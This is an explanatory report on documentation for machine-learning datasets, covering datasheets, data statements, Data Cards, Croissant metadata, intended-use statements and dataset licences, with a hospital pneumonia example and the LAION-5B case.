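# Datasheets and data statements for high-stakes machine-learning data: what they require and whether they change use

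## What dataset documentation is and how it is meant to affect use

Dataset documentation is a structured account of where a dataset came from, what it contains and which uses suit it. People who create machine-learning datasets write it mainly for users who had no part in creating them. The two best-known forms, datasheets and data statements, both date from 2018. Researchers have since proposed dozens of others, and some conferences, companies and legislatures now ask for them. There is far less agreement and evidence on whether the documents change how people use the data.

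### Datasets, labels and training

A dataset in machine learning is a collection of examples. In a medical dataset each example might be one patient, with entries for age, body mass index and smoking status. Many datasets also attach a label to each example, which is the answer a program should learn to give: this patient had a stroke, that one did not. Some labels occur naturally, as when a star rating accompanies a written review. Others come from annotators, who may be trained researchers or may be crowdworkers doing small paid tasks online.

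During training, a program works through the examples and adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The result is a model, which developers then test on examples they kept out of training. Flaws in the data affect both training and testing. If a dataset contains no patients over 70, the model learns nothing about them, and a test on examples from the same dataset will not reveal the gap.

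The people who use a dataset are often not the people who created it. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes a field that rewards new algorithms and takes data for granted. Careful work on data is slow and often unpaid, done on top of other duties, and at the time of writing, papers solely about datasets rarely got through review at the leading venues. Reusing a well-known dataset has an immediate benefit because results on the same data can be compared, so a dataset becomes more valuable as more people use it. Developers therefore have good reason to download existing data rather than make their own, but the download does not include what the creator knows about gaps in the data and shortcuts taken in producing it.

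This hardly matters in a student exercise, but it becomes serious in high-stakes use, where a system's errors or misuse can harm people's health, liberty, safety or livelihood. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets, on stroke and on diabetes, from Kaggle, a website where people share data and practise analysing it. Neither came with information on when, where, why or how it was collected, and the researchers could not verify that the data were authentic. They found 125 studies that had built clinical prediction models on the two datasets, and evidence that three of the models had reached clinical practice.

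Hutchinson and colleagues cite a study of predictive policing in precincts across the United States, where models forecast crime from past records. The records reflected racially discriminatory and corrupt policing. A model trained on such records can reproduce the injustice in its forecasts, and people may lose their liberty as a result.

### Two proposals from 2018

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020), first circulated as a draft in March 2018, took its idea from the electronics industry. An electronic component such as a capacitor comes with a document listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Engineers need this document because real capacitors differ from the idealised one in the equations, and a difference that is harmless in one circuit can ruin another. Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with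 answers to a list of questions, from why it was created to who will maintain it. They wanted creators to read the questions before collecting any data, when awkward answers could still change their plans. They also wanted users to know enough to choose suitable data and avoid misusing it by accident.

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) draws on a practice from psychology and medicine, where researchers describe the people they studied so that readers can judge how far the findings apply. A data statement describes a text or speech dataset. It records whose language the dataset contains, who labelled the data, and in what situation the language was spoken or written.

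Bender and Friedman use an invented case to show how a data statement could help. A hospital in the American Midwest builds a system that reads local tweets for early signs of infectious disease. It works well, and a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adopts it to read tweets from Abuja. There it misses local health trends and leads doctors to order unnecessary tests. After much searching, the developers trace the fault to a third-party component that selects tweets in English. The component was trained on carefully edited American and British text, so it discards most of the Nigerian tweets as "not English". A data statement for the component would have let the staff in Abuja see the mismatch beforehand.

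The story explains well how reused data goes wrong, but it assumes a lot of the staff, who would have had to read a statement for every component, notice the problem and get somebody to fix it. Bender and Friedman acknowledged that nobody could demonstrate the effects of data statements in advance, because the effects emerge only through practice.

The electronics analogy is imperfect because a component's datasheet, unlike a dataset's, relies on a system of standards. Bodies such as the International Electrotechnical Commission set out manufacturing conditions, operating characteristics and tests, so an engineer who reads a figure on a datasheet can find out which test produced it. A dataset seldom has a specification to be tested against. Gebru and colleagues did not intend a datasheet as "verification or proof" of what a dataset contains, and they accepted that creators cannot foresee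 every use.

Hutchinson and colleagues propose borrowing the requirements specification from software engineering to set out who needs the data, for which uses and with what properties. Once the dataset exists, a testing report should establish whether it meets those requirements. The datasheet could then include test results instead of relying only on what the dataset's creator remembers and is willing to disclose.

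Even testing would not make a dataset fully comparable to an electronic component. A capacitor works the same way in Minnesota and in Abuja, but whether a collection of English tweets is suitable for a system depends on whose language the system will process.

### Descriptions, recommendations and binding terms

Dataset documentation mixes statements of very different force, often on the same page, and readers easily confuse them.

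A description makes a claim about the data that can be true or false. Gebru and colleagues ask, for instance, how many examples a dataset contains and whether it identifies groups of people by age or gender.

A recommendation gives the creator's opinion about use. The same list includes a question about whether there are tasks for which the dataset "should not be used". Although this wording sounds like a prohibition, the answer is advice, so ignoring it may be foolish but is not in itself a breach.

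A binding term requires the user to do something or refrain from it, under a licence, a contract or a law. Gebru and colleagues ask creators to state any licence or terms of use that apply, but the datasheet only reports them. Suppose a creator advises against medical use in the documentation but releases the data under a licence that permits every use. A company that builds a diagnostic product from the data has disregarded the advice without breaking the licence, though it may still have to answer to medical regulators.

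No single test can therefore show whether documentation "works". A description has to be true and reach the right person, and a recommendation must also persuade that person. A binding term can succeed even if the user is not persuaded, but only if someone has the legal standing and the will to enforce it.

### Four ways documentation could improve practice

*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed frameworks and 22 empirical studies, with eight publications counted in both groups. It covers documentation of models and whole systems as well as data. It identifies four "theories of change", or accounts of how documentation could lead to better results.

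The most familiar way documentation is meant to affect use is by informing later users. A developer might learn that a dataset contains personal information, or that its creators collected the data without consent, before spending months on a model that company policy forbids.

Documentation could also help teams communicate. Many practitioners skim a document and then take their questions to a meeting, and designers often prefer talking to data scientists to relying on their documents. A short document may therefore be enough if it starts a useful conversation. This helps most within one organisation. People who use a component from another organisation may find it difficult or impossible to reach its makers, and most people who download a public dataset are in this position.

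Third, documentation can prompt ethical reflection in the writer as well as the reader. The evidence is mixed. In Boyd's experiment, readers with documentation raised ethical concerns unprompted more often than readers without it, but both groups struggled to form a concrete plan of action. Finally, documentation could improve development generally. Developers who must justify a choice in writing may choose more carefully, new staff can learn why a system was designed as it was, and auditors get a record they could not reconstruct from the system itself.

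All four are plausible, but Winecoff and Bogen concluded that evidence "directly linking" documentation to better governance outcomes is limited, and their own list of publications supports this. For 26 of the 37 frameworks, including both 2018 proposals, the only evaluation they record is a feasibility analysis, in which someone completes the documentation for a real or hypothetical case. Four more frameworks had no evaluation. A feasibility analysis shows that the documentation can be completed, but not that a stranger would read it or choose differently because of it.

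### The steps between a document and a change in use

A document can change how a stranger uses a dataset only if someone writes it accurately, it stays with the data, and the user reads it and then acts on it. If the document sets limits on use, someone must also enforce them.

The most obvious way for documentation to fail is that people do not write it. McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024) point out in *Data Statements* that a documentation toolkit brings no benefit if people do not use it. Winecoff and Bogen found that organisations seldom prioritise documentation unless a regulator or client demands it. Practitioners often expect it to count less towards promotion than product work, and the benefits frequently go to people other than those who write it.

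A document can be accurate about a whole dataset and still mislead readers about part of it. *XTREMESPEECH*, a four-country collection, has a full data statement that *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) cites as a strong example of good practice. Yet the Kenyan portion has a kappa of 0.13. Kappa measures agreement on labels beyond what chance would produce, with 1 as perfect agreement, so 0.13 is very poor. A reader who judged the Kenyan data by the collection's statement would trust those data far too much.

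Documentation also gets separated from data when people copy and merge datasets. Bender and Friedman anticipated this and asked anyone who builds a dataset from earlier ones to append the sources' data statements. But Hutchinson and colleagues observed that machine-learning data usually lacks version control and permanent identifiers, so a copy has no dependable link to its original.

A user can read a dataset's documentation, know that information is missing, and use the dataset anyway. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) describes a July 2026 preprint whose authors trained a stroke model on a dataset of unconfirmed origin and justified the choice by saying that the dataset was "widely adopted". Other users see the problem but lack the authority to act on it. Winecoff and Bogen cite an ethnographic study of an organisation that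 kept recording race in separate, mutually exclusive categories even though its staff recognised that identity is complicated.

Documentation can fail to change use in most cases even when each step usually succeeds. If each of the five steps from writing a document to acting on it succeeds four times in five, independently of the others, the document changes use in 0.8⁵ of cases, or about one in three. If enforcement is also needed and is equally likely to succeed, the figure falls to about one in four. These numbers are invented, and the steps are not independent, since a creator who bothers to write a document probably also takes some care over its accuracy. But the calculation shows how a field could improve its documents noticeably and see little change in how people use data.

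Documentation can also improve a dataset without most of these steps. A creator who drops a bad source while answering the questions improves the dataset for every user, including those who never open the datasheet. This benefit is also the hardest to observe, because the finished document doesn't show what the creator would have done without it.

### Many tools, few evaluations

Researchers have mostly designed new documentation forms. The scoping review *From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, February 2026) narrowed 1,582 items to 59 publications on dataset documentation. Of these, 51 propose tools and only 8 evaluate tools in practice. Thirty-one of the tools appeared between 2022 and 2024.

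The review also checked whether designers had involved stakeholders, such as the people who would have to use the tool. For 30 of the 51 tools, the publication doesn't mention doing so. The other 21 raise the subject, but only 10 involved any stakeholders, and only 2 built their input into the tool. These figures depend on what the publications reported, and the search, which dates from February 2025, covered only public material in English.

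Working with users can substantially change a documentation form. When Gebru and colleagues tried their datasheet questions on product teams at two large American technology companies, they found that teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in one section, so they spread those questions across the other sections. McMillan-Major and her co-authors revised data statements after a 2020 workshop in which 38 practitioners from 16 countries worked on 29 datasets.

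Designers who skip this stage can easily underestimate the labour they are asking for. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues report that creating a template for FactSheets, a form of documentation for AI services, takes six to twenty-four hours. Writers also need access to the right records. To answer a datasheet question about how much crowdworkers earned, for example, they need records that an employer may keep elsewhere or not at all.

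The review found little agreement on what documentation is for. Some designers want it to make dataset creators reflect, others want it to help users scrutinise data quickly, and others hope it will repair a disorderly system of data storage and reuse. The original proposals generally offered no evidence that they achieved these aims, although later studies supplied some for a few of the more widely adopted tools. There are more than six proposals for every evaluation, which supports the call by Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues for a pause in designing new tools and for research into what keeps organisations from adopting documentation.

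## The questions in datasheets and data statements

Gebru and colleagues arranged more than 50 datasheet questions in seven groups that follow a dataset from the decision to create it to its maintenance. Creators may skip questions that do not apply and add their own. To see what a useful answer contains, suppose a research team releases records from the emergency department of one city hospital so that others can train models to detect pneumonia.

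### The seven parts of a datasheet

The questions on motivation cover why the dataset exists, who created it and who paid for it. The hospital team might answer: "Our research unit created this dataset, with a public grant, to help decide whose chest X-ray a radiologist should read first." A developer who wants to screen people without symptoms can see that the team created the dataset for a different decision. The developer couldn't tell this from a vague answer such as "to advance medical AI".

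The largest group of questions covers composition. Creators state what one record represents, how many records there are, what the labels mean, what is missing and which errors they know of. They also say whether the records are a sample of something larger and, if so, whether the sample is representative. For data about people, they add which subpopulations the dataset identifies, how large each one is, and whether anyone could pick out an individual. The hospital's answer might run: "12,000 visits by 9,500 adults who had a chest X-ray for a cough or breathlessness. 30% of visits have the label 'pneumonia'. Smoking status is missing for 40% of visits." A developer who mistakes each visit for a new person may put one patient's visits in both the training and the test data, and the model's test score will then be too high.

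Under collection, creators explain whether they measured the data, asked people for it or inferred it from other data. They give the dates, the sampling method, who did the work and what they were paid, and any ethical review. They also say whether the people in the data knew about the collection, agreed to it and can still withdraw. The hospital answers, "Nurses measured temperature and oxygen level, patients told us whether they smoked, and the pneumonia label comes from the billing codes that clerks entered after discharge." Billing codes record what the hospital charged for, so a model trained on them learns to predict a charge for pneumonia, which usually but not always means that the patient had the disease.

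Most creators then change the data, and the questions on preprocessing, cleaning and labelling cover these changes. Gebru and colleagues give the example of a "bag of words", which keeps a text's words but not their order, so it does not suit tasks in which order matters. The hospital might write: "Where the oxygen reading was missing, we entered the average of the other readings. The archive also holds the raw data." Nurses may well skip the reading for patients who look healthy. Without the note, a developer would mistake the average for a real measurement and train the model on records that give healthy patients the oxygen level of sick ones.

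The part on uses covers how people have used the dataset, what else they could use it for, which of its features might lead to harm, and which tasks it does not suit. A good answer names a task and gives a reason. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers* (Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot, 2024) quotes a climate dataset whose creators warn against studying trends near the borders of the United States, because many weather stations there do not cover the whole period from 1950 to 2013. The hospital could be as specific: "Do not use these records to estimate how common pneumonia is, because a doctor had already sent every patient for an X-ray." Such a warning is only advice unless a licence or contract repeats it.

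Before release, creators answer the distribution questions, which cover who will receive the data, how and when, under which licence, and whether export controls or other people's rights restrict it. For example, if an outside company wrote the hospital's X-ray reports and allows only non-commercial use of them, a start-up should learn this before it builds a product.

The maintenance questions cover who looks after the dataset, how to reach them, where they list errors, whether they will update or delete the data, and what happens to old versions. The hospital might report that version 1.1 corrects the labels of 214 visits and that the archive will keep version 1.0. Without this information, two teams could compare scores without noticing that they had used different labels, and a developer could keep training on errors the hospital had already fixed.

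### What the composition answer lets a reader calculate

Suppose a developer trains a model on the hospital's records and tests it on records kept out of training. The model has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of the patients who have pneumonia, and 90% specificity, meaning that it clears 90% of those who do not. A walk-in clinic where 2% of patients have pneumonia is thinking of using it. The staff want to know how often a positive result will be right, which statisticians call the positive predictive value. It depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease:

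positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With the hospital's prevalence of 30%, this is 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. With the clinic's 2%, it is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.098), or about 16%. The same calculation in numbers of patients:

| Per 1,000 patients | Emergency department | Walk-in clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Have pneumonia | 300 | 20 |
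| Correct positive results | 270 | 18 |
| False positive results | 70 | 98 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 79% | 16% |

The model is the same in both places, but the clinic has far more healthy people for it to flag by mistake. If the clinic treated everyone with a positive result, more than four in five of those patients would get antibiotics they did not need. But the model would clear 884 patients per 1,000 and miss only 2 cases, so it might still help staff rule pneumonia out.

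Of these numbers, only the 30% comes from the datasheet. Sensitivity and specificity come from the developer's test, and the 2% has to come from the clinic's own records. A dataset's creator could answer every question in the datasheet and still leave out the 30%, because the questions require a description of the label but don't explicitly require how often each label occurs.

The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the clinic. Patients who walk into a clinic may have milder pneumonia, which a model trained on emergency cases could miss more often. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues cite research on pneumonia-detection models that worked poorly at other hospitals because of the conditions in which the original images were collected. They also found a real warning like the hospital's in the paper on Columbia Open Health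 Data, a clinical dataset. The paper says that such databases contain too many people with existing conditions, so they overestimate how common a condition is in the general population.

### How testing changed the datasheet

Gebru and colleagues refined the questions over about a year. They began by writing datasheets for two well-known datasets, one of face photographs and one for judging whether a text is positive or negative. This was an easy test because both datasets were unusually well documented by their creators, but it still revealed gaps, repetition and unclear wording in the questions. They then tried the questions with product teams and collected comments from dozens of researchers, practitioners, civil servants and lawyers.

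The early questions were too easy to answer with yes or no, so most now end with a request for a description. Gebru and colleagues also added the section on uses. The other large change was to split up the legal and ethical section, which product teams had avoided. Questions about consent, for example, are now among those about collection, so an engineer reaches them while describing how the data was collected. This makes the legal and ethical questions harder to skip as a group, but an ethics reviewer has to look in several places for the answers. Gebru and colleagues do not report how many teams answered these questions before and after the change.

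On the advice of lawyers, "Datasheets for Datasets" dropped questions that asked outright whether a dataset complied with regulations. Dataset creators instead supply facts that bear on compliance, such as the exact wording of the notice people received about the data collection. An engineer can answer such questions without making a legal judgement, and a company does not have to admit a violation in writing. But a reader may not learn from a complete datasheet whether the dataset is lawful.

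The questions are meant to vary by field. Researchers have since written versions for particular kinds of data, such as Healthsheet for health records, and have proposed extra questions on security.

### The elements of a data statement

The original data statement by Bender and Friedman has nine elements. The first is the curation rationale, which explains which texts the creators chose and why. The second is the language variety, given as a standard code and a description in words. The description should be more specific than "English", and Bender and Friedman suggest something like "English as spoken in Palo Alto, California". They cite surveys of two conferences in which between 33% and 81% of papers did not name the language they studied, and in every case it appeared to be English.

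Two elements of a data statement describe the speakers, who include writers, and the annotators. For speakers, the dataset's creators report age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status, the number of speakers, and whether any have a speech disorder. For annotators, they report similar details and any relevant training. The speech situation covers when and where people produced the language, whether they spoke or wrote it, whether they edited it, and the intended audience. Text characteristics are the genre and topic. The last three elements are recording quality, any other relevant information, and an appendix with the data statements of any earlier datasets included in this one.

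One of Bender and Friedman's examples, which describes labels for about 19,000 tweets in a study of hate speech, shows why the annotators matter. The researchers took some of their search terms from feminist Facebook groups and chose expert annotators partly for their views on intersectional feminism. A different group might well have labeled different tweets as hate speech, so anyone who plans to moderate a website with a model trained on these labels needs to know whose judgments it reflects.

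Bender and Friedman also proposed that every paper using a dataset include a 60- to 100-word version of its data statement, with a pointer to the full one. They wanted researchers to reconsider each time whether the dataset suited their work, even if they knew it well.

### Why data statements describe people

Datasheets include questions about people, such as whether they consented and how much crowdworkers earned, but they mostly treat people as the subjects of records. For example, creators say which subpopulations the dataset *identifies*, so if it has no age column, they can truthfully answer that it identifies no age groups. A data statement is supposed to describe the speakers' ages even if the dataset doesn't record them.

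Sociolinguists have found that pronunciation, word choice and grammar vary with age, class, region and other characteristics, and that people who use a second language carry over habits from their first. These differences appear in the text itself, so a model can learn them even when the dataset has no columns for those characteristics. Annotators' own experience of language also affects the labels they assign.

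If the hospital added the notes nurses type when patients arrive, its team would report in a datasheet how many notes there are, how many are blank and how they removed patients' names. In a data statement, they would add that 60 nurses at one hospital wrote the notes in a hurry, for colleagues who knew the local abbreviations. A developer in another city would probably find the data statement more useful, because it explains why a model that works well on these notes might fail on notes from elsewhere.

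Gebru and colleagues agree that, for language data, it may be valuable to document annotators' native language or socioeconomic status. McMillan-Major and colleagues tried a thought experiment with three other types of data: video for detecting motion, sensor readings for self-driving vehicles, and electrical signals for brain-machine interfaces. They judged that 11 of the 15 elements their form had by then would still apply, and that the four about language, speakers, annotators and situation would not. For medical data, dropping the element about annotators would be a mistake, because whether a specialist, a trainee or a billing clerk supplied the diagnosis affects how far anyone should trust it.

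### Later versions of the data statement

The second version followed the 2020 workshop with practitioners and a comparison with datasheets. It grew to 15 elements, with additions including preprocessing, limitations, ethical review and a glossary. Some changes responded to how workshop participants wrote their statements. Participants had filled the curation rationale with general introductions because it came first, so McMillan-Major and colleagues put a header and a summary before it. They had also used "recording quality" to report badly scanned text and dead links, so the element became "capture quality" and now covers such problems.

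McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) set out a third version of data statements, with 17 elements, in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*. This version adds distribution and maintenance, which datasheets already had, and replaces "speaker" with "language user" to include people who sign. The questions are worded so that creators can use them to plan a dataset as well as to describe a finished one. Creators who do not know something should say so rather than give up on the document.

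In the new version, creators link only to a dataset's immediate source instead of attaching the sources' statements. If dataset C comes from B and B comes from A, the statement for C refers only to B. This saves space, but a reader who wants to know about A has to go through B, and can't do so if a link is dead. For this reason, McMillan-Major and Bender ask creators to include enough detail for the statement to make sense alone.

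### Shorter and machine-readable forms

Few people will read 50 answers or 17 elements for every dataset they consider, so several designers have tried to make documentation quicker to read or readable by software.

Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) spent 24 months at Google developing Data Cards, which are structured summaries of datasets, and made 22 of them with 12 teams. Their template covers 31 aspects of a dataset, in rows that become more detailed from left to right. They chose this layout because dataset creators assumed that readers shared their deep technical knowledge and experience of similar data, but few did. When they brought together 30 experts from across the company, the experts had many examples of poor documentation but could not name an exemplary one.

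Because the cards share a structure, readers can compare datasets, and a manager can read only the summary while an engineer continues to the rest. The cards give less detail, and Pushkarna and colleagues present them as a complement to datasheets and data statements. They also limit the cards to readers who have access to technical expertise, so a patient whose records are in a hospital's dataset would need a different explanation.

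The Dataset Nutrition Label is modeled on the nutrition panel on packaged food. According to McMillan-Major and colleagues, it gives brief details in a standard format for experts and non-experts, and its designers later added intended uses. It is the quickest of these forms to read. But a label that gives the pneumonia rate as 30% may have no room to explain that every patient had already been sent for an X-ray, and the figure is misleading without that explanation.

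On Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets and models, the documentation appears as a dataset card on the dataset's own page. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues, 2021) describes the template's design. The person who uploads a dataset is often not its creator and may not know the answers, so each section starts with the words "More Information Needed", which anyone in the community can replace. Unlike a published paper, the card can change when somebody finds a problem. But if nobody fills in the sections, the card contains only headings and placeholder text.

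The consortium MLCommons designed Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets, so that search engines can find datasets and machine-learning programs can load them. Under MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), every description must include the dataset's name, creators, licence, publication date and files. It does not have to state who is in the data or which uses to avoid. An extension, MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* ("RAI" stands for "responsible AI"), covers those subjects. It has fields for biases, limitations, social impact and annotators' demographics, some of them modelled on Hugging Face's template.

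Most of these extra fields hold free text, which limits what a program can do with them. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS offers authors an online tool, the *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, that checks which fields are present and prompts for the missing ones. A program can easily detect an empty limitations field, but determining whether "none known" is an honest answer is much harder.

Version 1.1, from early 2026, turns more of the documentation into code. Creators can record which earlier dataset each file came from and who or what processed it. They can also attach an annotator's age and gender to every label, so a user could check whether older and younger annotators disagree. But McMillan-Major and Bender advise reporting demographics only for the dataset as a whole, to protect annotators' privacy.

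Creators can also tag a dataset with conditions of use. The hospital could mark its records as open only to non-commercial research, or only to research on one disease. These tags have an effect only if the software that loads the data checks them and refuses to continue, so MLCommons (2026) goes too far in calling Croissant an "active enforcer" of such rules. People can also overlook a wrong tag. The specification introduces one example as allowing general research use, but the example's code contains the tag for health, medical or biomedical use. A program would therefore apply a different condition from the one a person would probably take from the explanation.

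Croissant has spread much further than any documentation format that people must fill in by hand. MLCommons counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata. But a platform can generate the metadata from documentation it already holds, so the figure does not measure how many creators have thought about their data's limits.

### The dispute over automation

The people who write documentation would like software to do more of it. Participants in the 2020 workshop on data statements suggested automation, as did other language researchers. McMillan-Major and colleagues excluded comments about automatic generation from their analysis as out of scope, so there is no record of how many people wanted it or for which parts.

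Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets. They accept that it would be convenient, but creators would lose the chance to reflect on the dataset and change it. McMillan-Major and colleagues agree, and argue that automation tends to distance authors from their data. They also object to redesigning data statements for software, because that would make them harder for people to read. Their one exception is the standard language code, which would let a program list the languages that still lack data.

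The case for reflection depends on writers changing something as a result, and there is little evidence that they do. Pushkarna and colleagues report that creators of Data Cards noticed ways to improve their datasets, such as looking into why so many values were unknown, but this finding comes from case studies by the people who designed the cards. A team with no time to reflect may also write nothing, and a document produced by software could then be better than none if it has few errors.

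The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because only some of the questions can be answered from the data alone. A program can count the hospital's 12,000 visits, find the missing smoking data and calculate that 30% of visits have the pneumonia label, probably more reliably than a tired researcher. It cannot determine from the records alone that a doctor had sent every patient for an X-ray, or that nurses skipped the oxygen reading when someone looked well. Only people who were there know these things, and the walk-in clinic needs to know them too. Leaving the counting to software would give those people more time to write them down, but they may also mistake a mostly complete form for a finished one and not add the rest.

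At McMillan-Major and colleagues' workshop, someone from outside each project interviewed the dataset's creator, using the elements as questions. McMillan-Major and colleagues found that this drew out the right level of detail and made the writing more rewarding. But it takes two people's time, so it will not appeal to a team that wants automation to save labour.

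## Intended-use statements and licences

A datasheet contains one question about tasks the dataset does not suit and another about its licence, but the form does not require the two answers to agree. In March 2022, for example, the non-profit research organisation LAION released LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion links to images on the web with their captions. In the datasheet, an appendix to the paper *LAION-5B*, LAION wrote that "under no circumstance" should anyone put a model into production using the dataset as it stood, because of its known biases. It also ruled out military work, surveillance and decisions about people. In the same datasheet, it gave the licence as CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone use the material for any purpose, including commercial ones, if they credit the source.

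*LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022), the dataset's announcement, advised against building finished industrial products on the data because basic research on the safety of models trained on it was still under way. It also described the licence as posing "no particular restriction". The licence covered only the links and other metadata, which LAION owned, while the images remained under their own copyright.

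### What happened to LAION-5B

Stability AI had sponsored LAION-5B and soon built a product on it. According to TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the company trained successive versions of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, on subsets of the dataset. In *Stable Diffusion Public Release* (August 2022), Stability AI offered the model for commercial use and pointed users to its own web service, DreamStudio. ActuIA reported that DreamStudio gave new users 200 free credits and then charged about one euro for 100 images.

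Stability AI could answer that it trained on selected parts of the dataset and so did not use it "as is", a reading that the wording of the warning allows. But LAION had also cautioned against relying on its safety tags to make a "production-ready" subset, and elsewhere in the datasheet it called for research use only, without qualification. Under either reading, the company did not break the CC BY licence by selling a product. We can't tell from this case how many other companies read the warning and decided against using the dataset, because companies seldom announce such decisions.

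Stability AI then restricted its users more than LAION had restricted it. It released the model under a behavioural-use licence, which permits any use except those it lists and must accompany every copy.

The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images* reports that LAION removed 2,236 links and issued a replacement dataset after the Stanford Internet Observatory identified problems in December 2023. Hugging Face's decision, rather than LAION's advice or licence, took a copy of the original offline. Its notice, *Access to this dataset has been disabled*, cites legal issues and its own content policy. A host can disable a copy because it controls the download page, but it cannot reach copies that people already have.

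### What an intended-use statement does by itself

An intended-use statement usually binds nobody, but a developer who learns of a bias from it can filter the data, test for the problem or choose another dataset. The statement can also be evidence in court of what a user knew. Under British copyright law, a business that imports or sells an infringing copy is liable only if it knew, or had reason to believe, that the copy infringed. LAION wrote in its datasheet that it did not own the copyright in the images, so a company that had read this would struggle to claim it had assumed otherwise. A warning about medical use could similarly help an injured patient argue that a developer should have foreseen the harm, though how much would depend on the country and the claim. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet may also expose its creator's organisation to legal risks, which gives a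 cautious organisation a reason to write vaguely.

A creator who wants to enforce an intended-use statement has to make it a licence term. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) shows how to do this with existing documentation. One of its examples is a weather model that IBM trained on data from the north-eastern United States. The model's documentation reports very poor predictions elsewhere, so the paper drafts a clause under which the user agrees not to forecast weather outside the north-east. The clause gives the licensor something to enforce, but it restricts more than a warning about poor predictions would because, read literally, it would stop a researcher from measuring how badly the model performs in Texas.

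### Permission and promises

Copyright gives authors the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute their work, and a licence lets other people do some of these things on certain conditions. If a user goes beyond the licence, the licensor can sue for infringement, breach of contract, or both. A copyright licence can therefore restrict only what would otherwise need permission. For example, reading a published table and remembering a number from it needs no permission, so no licence condition can prevent it.

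A contract is a promise, so it can restrict acts that would otherwise need no permission, but it generally binds only the people who agreed to it. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, found that creators had used OpenAI's models to annotate about 12% of the datasets they audited. They regard the terms as a contract, which may not bind someone who downloads such a dataset from somebody else. Hospitals and other holders of restricted data often rely on contracts too, called data use agreements, which a named user accepts before receiving the data.

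Normally, only those who granted the licence or signed the contract can enforce it. Patients whose records are in a dataset cannot sue under its licence, and neither can people whom a model later misdiagnoses, although both groups may have claims under privacy or injury law.

### The kinds of licence

Mahari and colleagues traced the licences of 1,858 text datasets, which developers use to adapt language models to particular tasks. Creators had licensed 46% of the datasets for commercial use and limited 23% to non-commercial or academic use. The researchers found no licence for the other 31%. They argue that the creators of these datasets have imposed no conditions, so developers can often treat the data as open to commercial use. That is too permissive where copyright applies, because a creator who says nothing has not granted permission.

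Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which were written for software, require little more than keeping the copyright notice and the licence text. An attribution licence such as CC BY requires credit, which is tedious to give for hundreds of datasets. Mahari and colleagues found that developers often credit only the collection where they got a dataset, and this often falls short of what the licence requires.

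A share-alike licence requires anyone who distributes an adaptation to use the same terms. The most common licence in the audit, CC BY-SA 4.0, is share-alike, and Wikipedia uses a version of it. Mahari and colleagues considered it unclear whether a trained model counts as an adaptation. If it did, its developer would have to release it under the same licence, and a developer who had combined data under two different share-alike licences might be unable to comply with both.

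Non-commercial and research-only licences limit what a dataset may be used for. They covered 61% of the datasets from 2023 in the audit, against an average of 20% in earlier years. Part of the increase comes from data generated with commercial models, because the researchers counted OpenAI's terms as a non-commercial licence. The restricted datasets also covered more tasks, averaging 3.4 each against 1.7 for those licensed for commercial use, so a company that respects the licences can't use some of the most varied data.

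Behavioural-use licences list forbidden purposes, such as surveillance or unsupervised medical advice, and usually require users to pass the list on.

| Kind of licence | Main condition | Does it plausibly reach a trained model? |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Keep the notices | Rarely matters, since there is little to breach |
| Attribution | Credit the creator | Only if the model counts as an adaptation |
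| Share-alike | Release adaptations on the same terms | Unsettled, with large consequences if it does |
| Non-commercial or research-only | No commercial use | Can cover the copying done for training; later sale of the model is less certain |
| Behavioural-use | Avoid listed purposes and pass the list on | Yes for a user who accepted terms that mention models; doubtful for others |

A dataset's creator can try to make its licence cover models trained on the data by defining them as derivatives. The ImpACT licences from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) define a "derivative" of a dataset to include any model trained on some or all of it, and any application that contains such a model. This definition is clear enough for anyone who accepted the licence, but it cannot extend Ai2's copyright against those who did not.

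### When a user needs no licence

Copyright does not protect facts. In the hospital dataset from the previous section, a patient's temperature and the date of the visit are both facts. In the United States, the hospital might own copyright in its selection and arrangement of the records and in original text such as the nurses' notes, but not in the readings. A developer who extracted only the readings might need no permission under copyright law, even if the licence prohibited commercial use.

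The European Union gives database makers a separate right that protects a substantial investment in gathering or checking the contents, even if the contents are plain facts. The United States has no equivalent, and an American hospital generally could not claim the European right. The same table can therefore carry an enforceable restriction in one country and almost none in another.

Exceptions to copyright can also make a licence unnecessary. EU law lets universities and other research organisations copy works they can lawfully access, in order to mine them for patterns, and contracts cannot override this right. Other users may do the same unless the rights holder has reserved that use. The US doctrine of fair use is broader and less predictable. Courts weigh factors such as whether the new use transforms the original and whether it harms the original's market.

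Most arguments that training is fair use concern novels, photographs and other works made for human audiences. Mahari and colleagues distinguish these from datasets labelled for machine learning. A developer who trains on such a dataset uses it for the purpose it was made for, so the claim that the use is transformative is weaker.

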